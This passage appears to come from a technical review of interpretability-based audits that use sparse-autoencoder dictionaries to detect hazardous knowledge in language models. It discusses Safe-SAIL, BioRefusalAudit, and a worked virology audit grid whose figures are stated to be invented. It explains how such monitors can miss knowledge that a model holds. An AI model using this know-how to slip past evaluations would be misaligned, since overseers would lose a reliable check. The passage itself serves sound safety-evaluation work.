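Weng and colleagues attribute this to how little text concerns such subjects. Training reduces the average error over all text. If a subject accounts for 0.1% of tokens and 0.1% of the total error, halving its error lowers the total by only 0.05%. Reducing the error on all other text by 1% lowers the total by about 1%, or 20 times as much. Training therefore tends to assign features to common concepts, and with a large $k$ the dictionary can reconstruct a rare concept from many features that each have other uses.

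They tested this explanation on an artificial problem with 20 dimensions and 40 features, giving errors on the "safety" vectors a tenth of the normal weight. The number of features specific to safety again peaked at a moderate $k$. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how much it contributes in a real model, because the researchers built the low weight into the problem.

Their study also includes a small positive control. They asked the model for the main function of 20 pornographic websites, 50 times per site, and tracked three features related to adult content. For OnlyFans, the model usually identified adult content, yet all three features were nearly inactive. The researchers suggest that other features may have represented the information, or that the model may only weakly associate the site with explicit content. In either case, an evaluator who relied on these three features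 would have missed that the model could identify the site's adult content.

Because the test used paired texts, a low reading from Safe-SAIL is fairly good evidence that a text lacks the described concept, provided the text resembles those in the test. A low reading is weaker evidence about what the model knows, as the OnlyFans example shows.

### Dictionaries trained for biosecurity

In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) used both general and biology-trained dictionaries to study small Gemma models. The work is a single-author preprint from a hackathon weekend, and its findings are preliminary. The main results for Gemma 2 come from a general dictionary, while those for Gemma 4 come from a biology-trained one, because Google had not yet released a general dictionary for that model. The study therefore does not compare the two kinds of dictionary on equal terms.

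DeLeeuw trained three biology dictionaries with an extra objective for separating hazardous from harmless texts. The separation lasted only in the one trained on the WMDP papers. In the second, it disappeared even though the dictionary reconstructed the activations very well. The third, for Gemma 4, had about 5,000 documents on ordinary biology but only 22 prompts for learning the difference, and its separation collapsed partway through training. Training a dictionary on biology text therefore does not guarantee features for hazardous biology. A low reading from either failed dictionary could simply mean that the dictionary had no suitable feature.

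The choice of features had a similar weakness. DeLeeuw selected the features whose activations differed most between prompts close to a hazard and harmless prompts. He looked them up on Neuronpedia and found that many responded to general technical or governance vocabulary, so a prompt about safety regulations might activate them more than a prompt about a virus.

His main score compares the pattern of active features with the pattern he expected for the kind of reply the model gave. He derived the expected pattern from the same 75 prompts he used for the test. On those prompts, the average score for the hazard-related group was 1.29 standard deviations higher than for the harmless group. On a separate set of prompts with different wording, it was 0.97 standard deviations lower. A low score on one set of prompts therefore cannot support a claim about the other set, still less about the model's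 knowledge.

### A worked audit design

An evaluator can learn more by varying the texts deliberately and including cases with known answers. Suppose she wants to test a model's knowledge of a sensitive part of virology. All the numbers in this example are invented except one cost figure.

She varies three things: the source of the text (exam questions, research abstracts or encyclopaedia passages), the language (English, Spanish or Hindi), and the elicitation style (plain text to read, an open question or a chat turn). This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, or cells. Each cell has four sets of 100 prompts, none of which contains the answer it is testing:

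- **Target prompts** concern the sensitive part of virology, using proxy questions like those in WMDP.
- **Matched harmless prompts** concern plant physiology, with the same length, difficulty and format.
- **Positive controls** concern harmless facts in virology that are about as obscure as the target facts and that the model has already stated correctly without seeing the answer.
- **Negative controls** use the vocabulary of virology to ask about invented viruses, so no model can know the answers.

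A prompt gives a signal if its virology concentration is higher than that of 95 of the 100 harmless plant prompts in the same cell. The positive controls give the detection rate, and the negative controls show how often vocabulary alone produces a signal. The table shows five of the 27 cells. The last column is the probability that the model knows an answer when the prompt gives no signal, assuming a prior probability of 50%.

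| Cell | Virology concentration on target prompts | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Left after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, English, text to read | 18% | 95% | 70% | 14% |
| Exam questions, English, open question | 14% | 92% | 60% | 17% |
| Exam questions, Spanish, open question | 10% | 78% | 45% | 29% |
| Encyclopaedia, Hindi, text to read | 5% | 40% | 30% | 46% |
| Exam questions, Hindi, chat turn | 3% | 22% | 18% | 49% |

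The test misses 78% of the facts that the model is known to have, so failing to detect a fact lowers the probability that the model knows it only from 50% to 49%. If the evaluator had run only the Hindi chat prompts, she would have reported a virology concentration of 3%, and readers might have mistakenly concluded that the model knew little about viruses.

She should report the full ranges for the concentration of virology (3–18%), the detection rate (22–95%) and the false-alarm rate (18–70%). She should also include the full table, because noise will make the lowest and highest of the 27 results lie further apart than the true values. She should name the dictionary, explain how she chose its features and give a margin of error for each rate. With 100 independent controls, a measured detection rate of 92% has a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 96%.

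The controls also allow a rough estimate of how much of the target subject the model knows. If it knows a fraction $q$ of the answers, the expected share of target prompts with a signal is $T = qd + (1-q)f$, where $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{T - f}{d - f}$$

Suppose 76 of the 100 target prompts give a signal in the cell with English exam questions. The estimate is then (0.76 − 0.60)/(0.92 − 0.60), or 50%, with a 95% margin of about 31 percentage points either way from sampling error in the three rates. In the Hindi chat cell, $d$ and $f$ differ by only 4 points, so the estimate would be useless. The formula also assumes that the target prompts behave like the controls.

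Counting a signal in any of the 27 cells as a detection may not help. Suppose this rule raises the detection rate to 98% but the false-alarm rate to 88%. Finding no signal in any cell would then leave a probability of 0.02/0.14, or 14%, which is no better than the result from the best single cell. The evaluator should therefore also grade the model's answers to the same questions.

### Cost and coverage

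Running the grid's 10,800 prompts on each model costs little compared with writing them. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, or at least $48 per question. At that price, the 1,200 English items (400 for each source) would cost about $58,000. Translating them into two languages, at an assumed $15 per translation, would add $36,000, bringing the total to about $94,000. Changing an item's elicitation style costs almost nothing, and the evaluator can reuse the items for later models if she keeps them private.

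A cheaper design starts from one cell and changes one factor at a time, which needs seven cells instead of 27. It still needs every English item but only 800 translations, so the cost falls by about a quarter, to $70,000. However, it would not test combinations such as Hindi in a chat turn, where the detection rate was lowest.

The most serious objection is that no grid covers all prompts. A long conversation or a prompt found by automated search might still reveal the knowledge, so the audit cannot show that the model lacks it. The objection is weaker against a comparison of two models on the same 27 cells, because the comparison concerns only the prompts in the grid.

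The evaluator can also test how well the grid generalizes by setting aside a fourth source, such as lecture transcripts, and running it only after fixing the threshold and recording the range. If the detection rate is 60% on the transcripts but 80–95% on the other English sources, the range was too narrow, and she should widen it before anyone relies on it.
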